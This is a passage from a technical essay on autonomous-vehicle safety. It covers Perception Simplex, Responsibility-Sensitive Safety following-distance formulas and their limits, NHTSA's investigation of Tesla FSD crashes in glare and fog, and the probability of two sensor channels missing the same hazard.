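| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found that the true state was outside the learned range in the 12 remaining cases. On new test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. At ten estimates a second, that would mean almost one wrong range every second, although such errors probably come in clusters. Even if they had found no errors in the roughly 1,000 pairs they set aside for validation, the error rate could still have been 0.3 percent, by the 3/n bound.

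The table also suggests that the range depended on more than the weather. All three steering methods used the same perception on the same roads, but one failed nine times and another never failed. Perhaps Pure Pursuit brought the car into positions that were rare in the training data. If so, a contract measured with one controller may not hold with another.

Contracts work better for errors in numerical estimates than for objects that perception misses completely. If a contract permits the output "no vehicle ahead" when a truck is nearby, the car must always drive as though a truck might be in front of it. Perception Simplex handles that case better because its second detector locates the truck independently. However, contracts can cover tasks such as lane keeping, for which Bansal and colleagues offer no verified algorithm.

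### Learned and conventional software in production cars

Carmakers have begun to sell cars with a similar division of labour. NVIDIA describes the DRIVE AV software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as a dual-stack design. An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel, adding redundancy and limiting what the network can do. On its *Mercedes Benz* page, NVIDIA calls the resulting function "Level 2++", a level that does not exist on SAE's scale. At SAE Level 2, the driver remains the fallback.

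The new S-Class is meant to use the same pairing without that driver. Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the car will have Level 4 software with end-to-end and classical stacks running in parallel, and that NVIDIA plans to offer rides in it through Uber. All three accounts come from NVIDIA, which sells the system. NVIDIA also notes that Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but the award covers the whole car, so it doesn't measure how much the second stack contributed.

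A second stack described as "classical" may still be unverified or contain learned components. For example, a planner with hand-written rules needs a list of obstacles, and if a second neural network supplies that list, both stacks may miss the same object. The second stack offers the protection of Perception Simplex only if it has its own way of detecting obstacles and can override the first.

Deciding which stack should prevail is also difficult. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report that safety experts at a 2024 seminar called this arbitration an open problem. The experts suggested plausibility checks, such as testing whether an object's movement is consistent over time, which would have exposed the error in Tempe. They also warned against claiming that two components are diverse without proof that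 they are different enough.

### Small objects, needless braking and unsafe stops

A geometric detector may miss many objects. A plank or a fallen exhaust pipe may be too low, and a surface that rises at less than 10 degrees counts as road. A coarse lidar can also miss thin objects. The simulated lidar takes a measurement every degree, so an obstacle 21 metres away must be about 37 centimetres wide to be certain of a hit, which is only slightly less than the width of a pedestrian seen from the side. With Waymo's lidar, 5 centimetres is enough. The model covers only things that stick up from the road, so it excludes holes.

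Bansal and colleagues reply that these limits are known in advance, unlike those of a neural network. A regulator could set the smallest height that cars must detect, and a manufacturer could then choose a lidar and a maximum speed to match. This is an advantage, but a car that had to guarantee detection of a 10-centimetre object might have to drive very slowly.

Overhanging objects can cause the detector to brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. The software should ignore a sign well above the car but brake for the side of a trailer, like those in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. The proof covers raised obstacles if enough beams hit them, but the software must still correctly estimate whether the car would fit underneath.

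The whole guarantee also depends on the lidar. Fog, smoke and dust can absorb the beams or return false echoes, and glass or very dark surfaces may return nothing. The researchers propose lowering the speed limit in fog, but the car then needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which they leave to other work. If Apollo's networks and the safety layer use the same lidar, a fault in it affects both. A computer crash can be just as serious. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, and fails if an operating system crash stops the simple controller or the switch.

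Needless braking is probably the biggest practical problem. The car brakes if either detector finds a hazard, so it misses fewer hazards but brakes for false alarms from both detectors, as with the radar and camera in the Culver City example. The proof sets a limit on misses but not on false alarms. In one simulated drive past a car in the next lane, the safety layer caused only slight extra braking. Four years later, however, some of the same researchers wrote that the design's caution can make a car perform much worse even when the networks are working properly.

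The later *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer detects an obstacle that the learned software missed, it first sends the obstacle's position to that software and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the safety layer accepts it; otherwise, it brakes. The safety layer may also use the learned lane detector, for example to tell whether an obstacle is in the car's lane. The design allows this because the lane detector does not depend on the obstacle detector, so an error in one cannot spread to the other.

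This could reduce false alarms, but it brings a learned component back into the safeguard. They describe lane detection as typically reliable, but it failed at Mountain View. The misread lane there led straight to the barrier, so the barrier would still have been a reason for the safety layer to brake. A different misreading could place a real obstacle outside the car's lane.

The new exchange also helps where a full stop is dangerous, such as on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The original Perception Simplex can only brake. Its designers give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. This is because swerving or stopping might cause a worse collision, and the safety layer cannot assess that risk.

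A simple fallback can be a manoeuvre other than stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground. Because an aircraft cannot stop in the air, the backup controller rolls it level and pulls up. A car could have a verified manoeuvre for pulling onto the shoulder, but its safety layer would have to detect the shoulder, check that it was empty and predict the traffic beside the car. Each of these tasks would need an algorithm simple enough to verify.

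Troubitsyna and colleagues argue more generally that conventional safeguards increase confidence in a learned system but remove much of its ability to generalise, and that a rule-based monitor may be impossible to write for some learned components. This is a strong objection to checking every decision by rule, but a weaker one to a safeguard that acts only when something solid is in the car's path and the network has not reported it.

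## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: fixed rules on distance and braking

Perception Simplex gives a car a second way to measure the distance to an obstacle. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes the measured distance is correct and limits what the car may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and software for driver assistance. The planning software may be a neural network, but its commands must stay within explicit limits on distance and braking.

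Like Kalra and Paddock, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not believe that test driving alone could show that a car is safe. Checking their target of at most one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They also distrusted simulation, because a simulator that predicts crashes correctly for one planner may not account for another planner confusing human drivers with an odd manoeuvre. They wanted rules simple enough that a proof could replace this part of the testing.

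No rule can prevent every collision, since drivers in neighbouring lanes can always swerve into a car that is boxed in. RSS is therefore modelled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car should never cause a crash, and it should make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. In plain words, the five rules are:

1. Stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes hard.
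2. Don't cut in so sharply that others have no time to respond.
3. Don't insist on the right of way. If a car is stuck in the junction when the light turns green, wait for it.
4. Be careful where buildings, parked cars or other obstacles could hide someone.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another one.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule has an exact formula. The minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is

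d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v is the car's own speed, and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the car starts to brake.
- a is the most the car might accelerate during that delay.
- b is the weakest braking the car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead.

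The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it stops.

When the lane cleared at Culver City, the Tesla was travelling at 21 mph (9.4 m/s) towards a stationary fire truck, so w is zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the formula gives

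d = 4.7 + 0.25 + 10.4²/8 ≈ 18.5 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Assumed braking (b) | Minimum distance at 21 mph |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 59.0 m |
| 2 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 18.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 14.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 11.7 m |

If the designers assume braking of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car may respond 4.5 metres too late. In the worst case the formula covers, it would hit the truck at about 13 mph.

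Behind a moving vehicle, B matters as well. For a test on recorded German motorway traffic, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the car behind and 8 m/s² for the one ahead. At 100 km/h, these values give a minimum distance of 48 metres. The 6 m/s² was chosen to roughly match a German rule of thumb that drivers should keep half their speed in km/h as a distance in metres. If the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the minimum would double to about 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high B covers more of what could happen, but that traffic can't flow if every car assumes the one ahead could stop instantly.

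### Why cars that keep the rules cannot collide

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is below the minimum. The car behind must then make a "proper response": it may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the vehicle ahead is an induction over time:

1. The car starts driving only when the distance is safe.
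2. While the distance stays safe, there can be no collision, because two cars have to come too close before they can touch.
3. If the distance falls to the minimum, the car makes the proper response. The formula allows for the worst case from exactly this point, so the car either regains a safe distance or stops in time.
4. In both cases the car is back in a safe state or standing still, and the argument starts again.

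Sideways movement has its own minimum distance, and a situation is dangerous only when the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too short. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest. These limits never contradict one another, partly because no rule requires a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind. If one did, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

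If all road users keep the rules, no two of them can collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "Utopia". It depends on these premises:

- The car detects every relevant road user and obstacle, and measures positions and speeds correctly.
- The car responds within ρ and can really brake by b.
- The vehicle ahead brakes no harder than B and does not roll backwards.
- People and vehicles hidden from view move no faster than the rules assume.
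- Everyone else makes the proper response too.

### One undetected object

The first premise failed at Culver City. With the parameters above, an RSS check that had the truck's position would have triggered the proper response about 24 metres away, 1.9 seconds before the actual impact, and the car would have stopped in time. The Tesla detected the truck only 6.6 metres away, when the car was travelling at 30 mph and the formula required 33 metres. Until then, the software's data showed an empty lane ahead, so accelerating towards 80 mph would not have broken any distance rule.

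A wrong speed estimate can also make an RSS check unreliable. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². Someone standing still could move 50 centimetres before stopping. For someone walking at 1.7 metres per second, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe, the same formula gives 2.9 metres. Uber's software kept discarding her tracking history and treating her as stationary, so an RSS check using its output would have left her far too little room.

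Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list missed objects among the remaining causes of crashes. Their proof does not reduce these misses, which they propose to make extremely rare by combining separately developed sensor systems. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS as the switch in a Simplex architecture. The proper response takes over when the distance rule is broken, and the main planner resumes once the car is clearly back at a safe distance. This switch has the same weakness as earlier versions of Simplex unless something like Perception Simplex supplies the distance.

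### Tests in simulation and on recorded traffic

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) tested an RSS rule for junctions. In the simulations, one car kept its speed for the response time and then braked fully, while another approached with varying acceleration. No run that met the RSS condition at the start ended in a collision, and the condition flagged only a few harmless cases as unsafe. The simulated cars behaved as the rule assumes, so these runs test its mathematics.

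Traffic that breaks RSS's assumptions is a harder test. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an RSS safeguard with a learned one called DPAS. Both safeguards supervised the same simple car-following program and could intervene only by braking.

| | RSS | DPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 7,193 km | 7,206 km |
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
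| Hard braking events | 666 | 420 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The collision rates are far above those on real roads because the test made dangerous encounters more frequent. After correcting for this, the learned safeguard had 3.2 fewer collisions per million kilometres. Chance could easily explain the difference between 61 and 54, but not the difference in hard braking, which supports the complaint that RSS intervenes too often.

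*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (2025) makes the same criticism after testing RSS on recorded traffic from Shanghai. Its modified version changes the acceleration term, among other things. In the German example, that term accounts for almost 16 of the 48 metres because the car is assumed to be possibly accelerating at 5 m/s². A car that controls its own acceleration could often use a much lower value.

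From the start, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overcautious driving, because it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that RSS need not reduce the flow of traffic. It also adapts the braking profile for driver assistance, so that a car with a human driver could brake early and gently to stay within the rules. Some caution is intentional, and *ScenePilot* (2026) considers it desirable in a car on the road. To search for difficult test scenarios, however, *ScenePilot* replaces the RSS distances with ones closer to the physical limit.

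### Slopes, ice and unknown brakes

The most detailed criticism is in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which examines the information about brakes and roads that the formula requires. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the project and employed Weast.

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the original formula misses because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Suppose both travel at 25 m/s, the one ahead brakes at 0.3 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the one behind brakes at 1 g. The car behind stops in a much shorter distance, so the formula allows a following distance of zero. But during the response time, the car behind is still accelerating while the one ahead is already slowing, so it needs a following distance of 1.4 metres to avoid a collision. The original proof assumed that the car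 behind has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues added a term for the opposite case.

Roads cause more trouble. Tyres can brake a car by at most μg on level ground, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a descent, gravity works against the brakes, and steering through a bend uses up some of the grip. On ice with μ = 0.1, a 10 percent descent cancels all the braking force, and no following distance is long enough. The car ahead may also be braking on a cleared strip of road while the car behind has its wheels on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance for many combinations of brakes, again with both vehicles at 25 m/s (56 mph) and a response time of half a second:

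| Braking of the car behind | Hardest braking of the vehicle ahead | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 41 m |
| Over 1 g | Up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |

A car that always prepared for the case in the first row would be useless on a dry summer day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested separate parameters for wet or icy roads and wanted regulators to set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) defends such values by pointing out that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a race car either. But brakes and tyres vary, and Koopman and colleagues note that any limit will be wrong for some vehicles.

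Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, such as a flat, dry motorway or an icy hill. Engineers prove the safe distance for the worst case in each region, and the car chooses the region from what it knows. For example, it would assume patches of ice after rain in freezing weather, even if it had detected none. The proof holds only if the car chooses the right region. That choice is uncertain, but engineers can test it separately, which is an improvement. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

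### Crashes without blame

RSS also permits some driving that can end in a crash. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres behind the vehicle ahead to be sure of stopping after a cut-out like the one at Culver City. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that requirement because drivers commonly keep much less distance. Under RSS, a car may instead assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that assumption is wrong and the car has no room to swerve, it hits the stopped vehicle, and under RSS neither is responsible.

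Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car passing a row of parked vehicles may assume that nobody will suddenly run out from between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving becomes impossible if a driver has to prepare for everything, but that the car must still try to avoid a crash once it detects the person. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, concludes that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers.

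Blame is a sensible basis for deciding what a planner may do, but a poor measure of a car's safety. A regulator who wants fewer deaths should count every crash, including those in which the rules don't blame the car.

### IEEE 2846 and current use

Someone still has to decide what behaviour it is reasonable to expect from other road users. One question in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the international engineering body, is whether a car should expect another road user to suddenly jump into the road. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. Weast chaired the group that wrote it until 2022, when Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair, according to an IEEE (2022) status report.

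The standard does not require RSS, and developers can apply the standard's assumptions to other models. The IEEE working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from its scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document from 2024 explains how to find suitable values for the assumptions. In China, an industry alliance based a 2019 standard directly on RSS, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

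Mobileye's driving software is the main commercial use of the rules. Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reports that Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van uses an RSS-based driving policy. Uber planned to offer rides in the van in Los Angeles from 2026. Mobileye (2026) reported in September that vehicles with its system held more than 60 percent of Germany's valid permits for testing Level 4 cars, which is evidence of adoption but not of safety. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review of the company's processes and organisation. Mobileye's announcement about the review does not mention RSS.

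*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where any network delay adds to the response time. In the Culver City example, each extra tenth of a second of delay would add about 1.6 metres to the minimum distance.

### "Provably safe", given assumptions

In 2024, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used RSS to argue that proofs can be useful for machines in the physical world. It proposed a car with three layers: a verified operating system core, sensors with known failure rates, and simple verified code that blocks any command from the neural network that would break the RSS rules. The original version stated that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

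One critic called this plainly false. The road might be more slippery than the software estimates, the car might misread the layout of a junction, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. The critic argued that the proof covers a simplified world and that the hard part is applying it to real streets. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, but maintained that a safe driver, human or not, is one who does not cause harm, and that no car can prevent all harm by others.

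Another commenter objected that causes are hard to assign. If a car skids on ice, the car might be at fault, or the city that didn't salt the road. The same commenter pointed out that Mobileye promises in one document to protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability", which gives the company a reason to make the model look more complete than it is. A third doubted that the blocking code could work, because it would either restrict the car too much to drive well or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. The author replied that most of the rules come down to limiting speed, which is easy to check. That is true of the following distance, but the fifth rule, which the author conceded is the hardest, requires the car to find an escape route.

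The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich focused on perception. The software would have to detect when a scene is unlike anything it has learned, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if the stated assumptions are true, and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. The author agreed and renamed the post.

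The new name is more accurate, but the post still treats sensor reliability as a largely solved engineering problem. Engineers can measure how often a lidar breaks down, but the heavy tail of rare situations makes it much harder to measure how often a neural network misses an object. RSS does not reduce reliance on the assumption that perception is reliable, whereas Perception Simplex does so for the obstacles its proof covers.

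## Tesla's camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust, and the case for independent sensors

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can keep a car away only from objects its perception system has detected, and cameras detect less in sun glare or dust. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in such conditions that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD works on city streets as well as motorways but, despite its name, is a Level 2 system. It relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

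### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

The investigation started with four crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured one person. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

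NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency's summary of the earlier stage of the investigation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

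NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras have become unreliable and fails to warn the driver appropriately. This is narrower than alleging that cameras work badly in fog, and Tesla could in principle fix the alleged defect without adding a sensor.

### The software that checks the cameras

When Tesla stopped using radar, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is no longer usable and alert the driver. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle for the driver to avoid it by braking. Fog and low sun also impair the driver's view, so the cameras and the driver who is meant to take over can fail for the same reason.

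Drivers may not have realised they needed to take over. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether 15 public statements match what the system can do. In one, Elon Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

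Tesla began work on a better version of the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. That is a weak result, since it may not have prevented those three, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both versions.

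The degradation detector itself appears to be a learned component. NHTSA asks for the training and test data behind two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. The answers would be direct evidence of whether the data lacked these cases. NHTSA describes the conditions as relatively common, and according to one of the Tesla posts it quotes, the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year, so it encounters plenty of low sun. If the training set contained few such examples, the reason is more likely that nobody had selected and labelled the recordings than that the conditions were rare.

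The detector's threshold may matter as much as its data. Adjusting it to reduce needless alerts makes late or missing alerts more likely. NHTSA therefore also wants Tesla's counts of correct and false detections, and the dates of and reasons for any threshold changes.

Tesla has since changed how FSD uses its cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Musk said the network receives raw readings from the camera's sensor instead of a processed picture. Raw readings could help a great deal where processing washes out detail around the sun, but they can't recover detail from pixels already at their maximum value, or restore light that fog and dust scatter before it reaches the lens.

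A larger update, FSD version 15, began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. Tesla says it improves the critical intervention rate, which measures how often a human has to step in, 25-fold, but Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, notes that the company has not published the underlying rate. 奇闻风向标 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD v15推出 安全关键性能提升25倍*, also lists better detection of debris and standing water and more natural speeds in bad weather. The overall figure is weak evidence of improvement in glare or fog. If poor visibility caused no more than 4 percent of the earlier interventions, the total could fall 25-fold without any improvement in those cases.

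### Gaps in the evidence

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. Calculating a crash rate from nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare, and judging that rate would require a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, described in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA is examining numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

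NHTSA also has not established that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Its July letter refers to a file titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA now wants the related internal messages, test records and technical documents, and considers the file relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the file almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. But the file is not public, and its title doesn't show whether it describes a test, a proposal or something else.

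Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about this file. The investigation remains open, and it is not publicly known whether Tesla met the later deadline.

### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021. A month earlier, Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to drop, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Tesla started with these two models because it sold more of them and could gather data faster. GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* reports that the Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets kept their radar for the time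 being. Tesla later issued instructions, *Disable Front Radar Sensor*, for unplugging the radar in cars that already had one.

Some driver-assistance features were limited or inactive until Tesla restored them through software updates. Krisher (2021) reported that NHTSA stopped listing the affected cars as having automatic emergency braking (AEB) and three other safety functions. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its top award. They acted because the cars no longer had radar, not because any had failed a test.

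Musk argued that cameras deliver far more data per second than radar or lidar, and that radar was worth the complexity of integrating it only if it meaningfully increased the signal-to-noise ratio. Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* also quotes him as expecting vision software to far outperform radar as it improved. He asked which sensor the software should rely on when radar and vision disagree, and preferred to invest in vision, which he considered more precise.

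The comparison of data rates is a weak argument because a camera pointed at a low sun still delivers millions of pixels, but few of them may contain information about a lorry in front of the sun. A radar that adds only that lorry's distance and speed would then be more useful than another million pixels.

The argument about noise is better, because the car radars of the time had coarse resolution and often confused signs and bridges with obstacles. Musk wrote to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made the car less safe. Lambert replied that high-definition radars were already available. He published the messages in 2025, and Electrek now describes these radars as widespread.

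### When camera and radar disagree

Extra data can't make the best possible decision worse, since software could always ignore it. Real software may weigh it badly, however, so Musk's question about disagreement needs an answer. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks one in 10,000 stretches of road, and radar detects 95 percent of such vehicles. If radar registers an obstacle and the camera does not, the odds that the obstacle is real are about

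(1/10,000) × 0.95 × m/f

where m is the share of stopped vehicles that the camera misses, and f is the share of clear stretches on which radar registers an obstacle that isn't there. The formula assumes that the two sensors err independently. With invented values for m and f, the chance of a real obstacle is:

| | Coarse radar (f = 1 in 100) | Precise radar (f = 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view (m = 1 in 1,000) | 0.001% | 0.1% |
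| Strong glare (m = 1 in 3) | 0.3% | 24% |

Musk's preference for the camera makes sense with the coarse radar, even in glare, because only about one such alarm in 300 would be real. With the precise radar, almost one in four would be real, which is reason enough to slow down. But the software can respond correctly only if it detects that the camera is in glare, and NHTSA is investigating that ability.

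Removing radar did not immediately end needless braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA (2026) wrote that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the 2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After software changes in early 2022, reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

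The decline in complaints about false braking supports Tesla's claim that a camera-only system can improve through software, although publicity also affected how many people complained. Raising the threshold for braking would also reduce complaints, but it would make the car miss more hazards. In the FSD investigation, NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility had this effect.

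Waymo and Mobileye use cameras, radar and lidar, and argue that each sensor covers weaknesses of the others. They also say that disagreement between sensors is useful because it can reveal that one has failed. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, and Tesla, which has sold millions of cars without lidar, has a commercial interest in the opposite view. Waymo's low crash rate is not enough to decide between the two views, because its cars also differ from Teslas in software, maps and service areas.

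### How far two channels reduce the risk

Mobileye's design for driverless cars has two separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Each produces its own description of the surroundings, so a camera dazzled by glare can't corrupt what the other channel detects. Mobileye, which sells the system, presents this separation as a major safety advantage.

If each channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss one hazard in 100 million (10,000 × 10,000). The car gets the full benefit of this only if it brakes when either channel detects a hazard. The Culver City car's emergency braking required both sensors to detect the hazard.

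The result changes dramatically if even a few misses have a common cause. If p is the miss rate of each channel and β is the share of misses that defeat both at once, the joint miss rate is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Hazards missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
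| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

When 1 percent of misses are shared, common causes account for about 99 percent of the joint misses. If engineers then made each channel ten times more reliable, the joint miss rate would fall only tenfold, not a hundredfold, unless they also reduced the share of common causes. Even with 10 percent shared misses, though, two channels together miss only a tenth as many hazards as one.

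Software developers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions that students at two American universities had written separately from one specification. They ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed about 1 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

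A camera and a radar measure different physical properties, so their errors should overlap less than those of 27 programs given the same inputs. But two channels from one company may still share a power supply or a gap in the training data.

Testing two channels separately takes far fewer hazards than testing them together, but only if their misses are assumed to be independent. By the 3/n bound, a channel must face 30,000 hazards without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. If two such channels miss independently, both miss the same hazard less than once in 100 million, which would take 300 million hazards to show directly. But to show that fewer than 1 percent of the camera's misses are shared, a tester needs about 300 hazards that the camera missed and the other channel caught. If the camera misses one hazard in 10,000, collecting those takes 3 million hazards, as many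 as it takes to show directly that the joint rate is below one in a million. Tests in deliberately bad conditions are faster because misses are more common, but they cover only the causes of shared misses that engineers already suspect.

### Fog, glare and the choice of a second sensor

Weather can make two sensors fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose 1 percent of hazards occur in fog, and each of two channels misses nine in 1,000 hazards in fog but only one in 100,000 in clear air. Each channel then misses about one in 10,000 on average, as before. Even if their misses in fog are independent of each other, both channels miss about one hazard in 1.2 million, some 80 times the rate found by multiplying the averages. If the second channel instead misses one in 10,000 in any weather, both miss only one in 100 million.

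The best partner for a camera therefore depends on what impairs it. Fog is a problem for lidar too, because lidar also uses light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance V over which fog leaves 5 percent of a light beam, so the share left after a distance d is 0.05^(d/V). A camera receives light that has crossed the fog once, whereas a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. For a pedestrian 60 metres away, this gives:

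| Visibility | Light left after one crossing (camera) | Light left after two crossings (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 2.7% | 0.08% |

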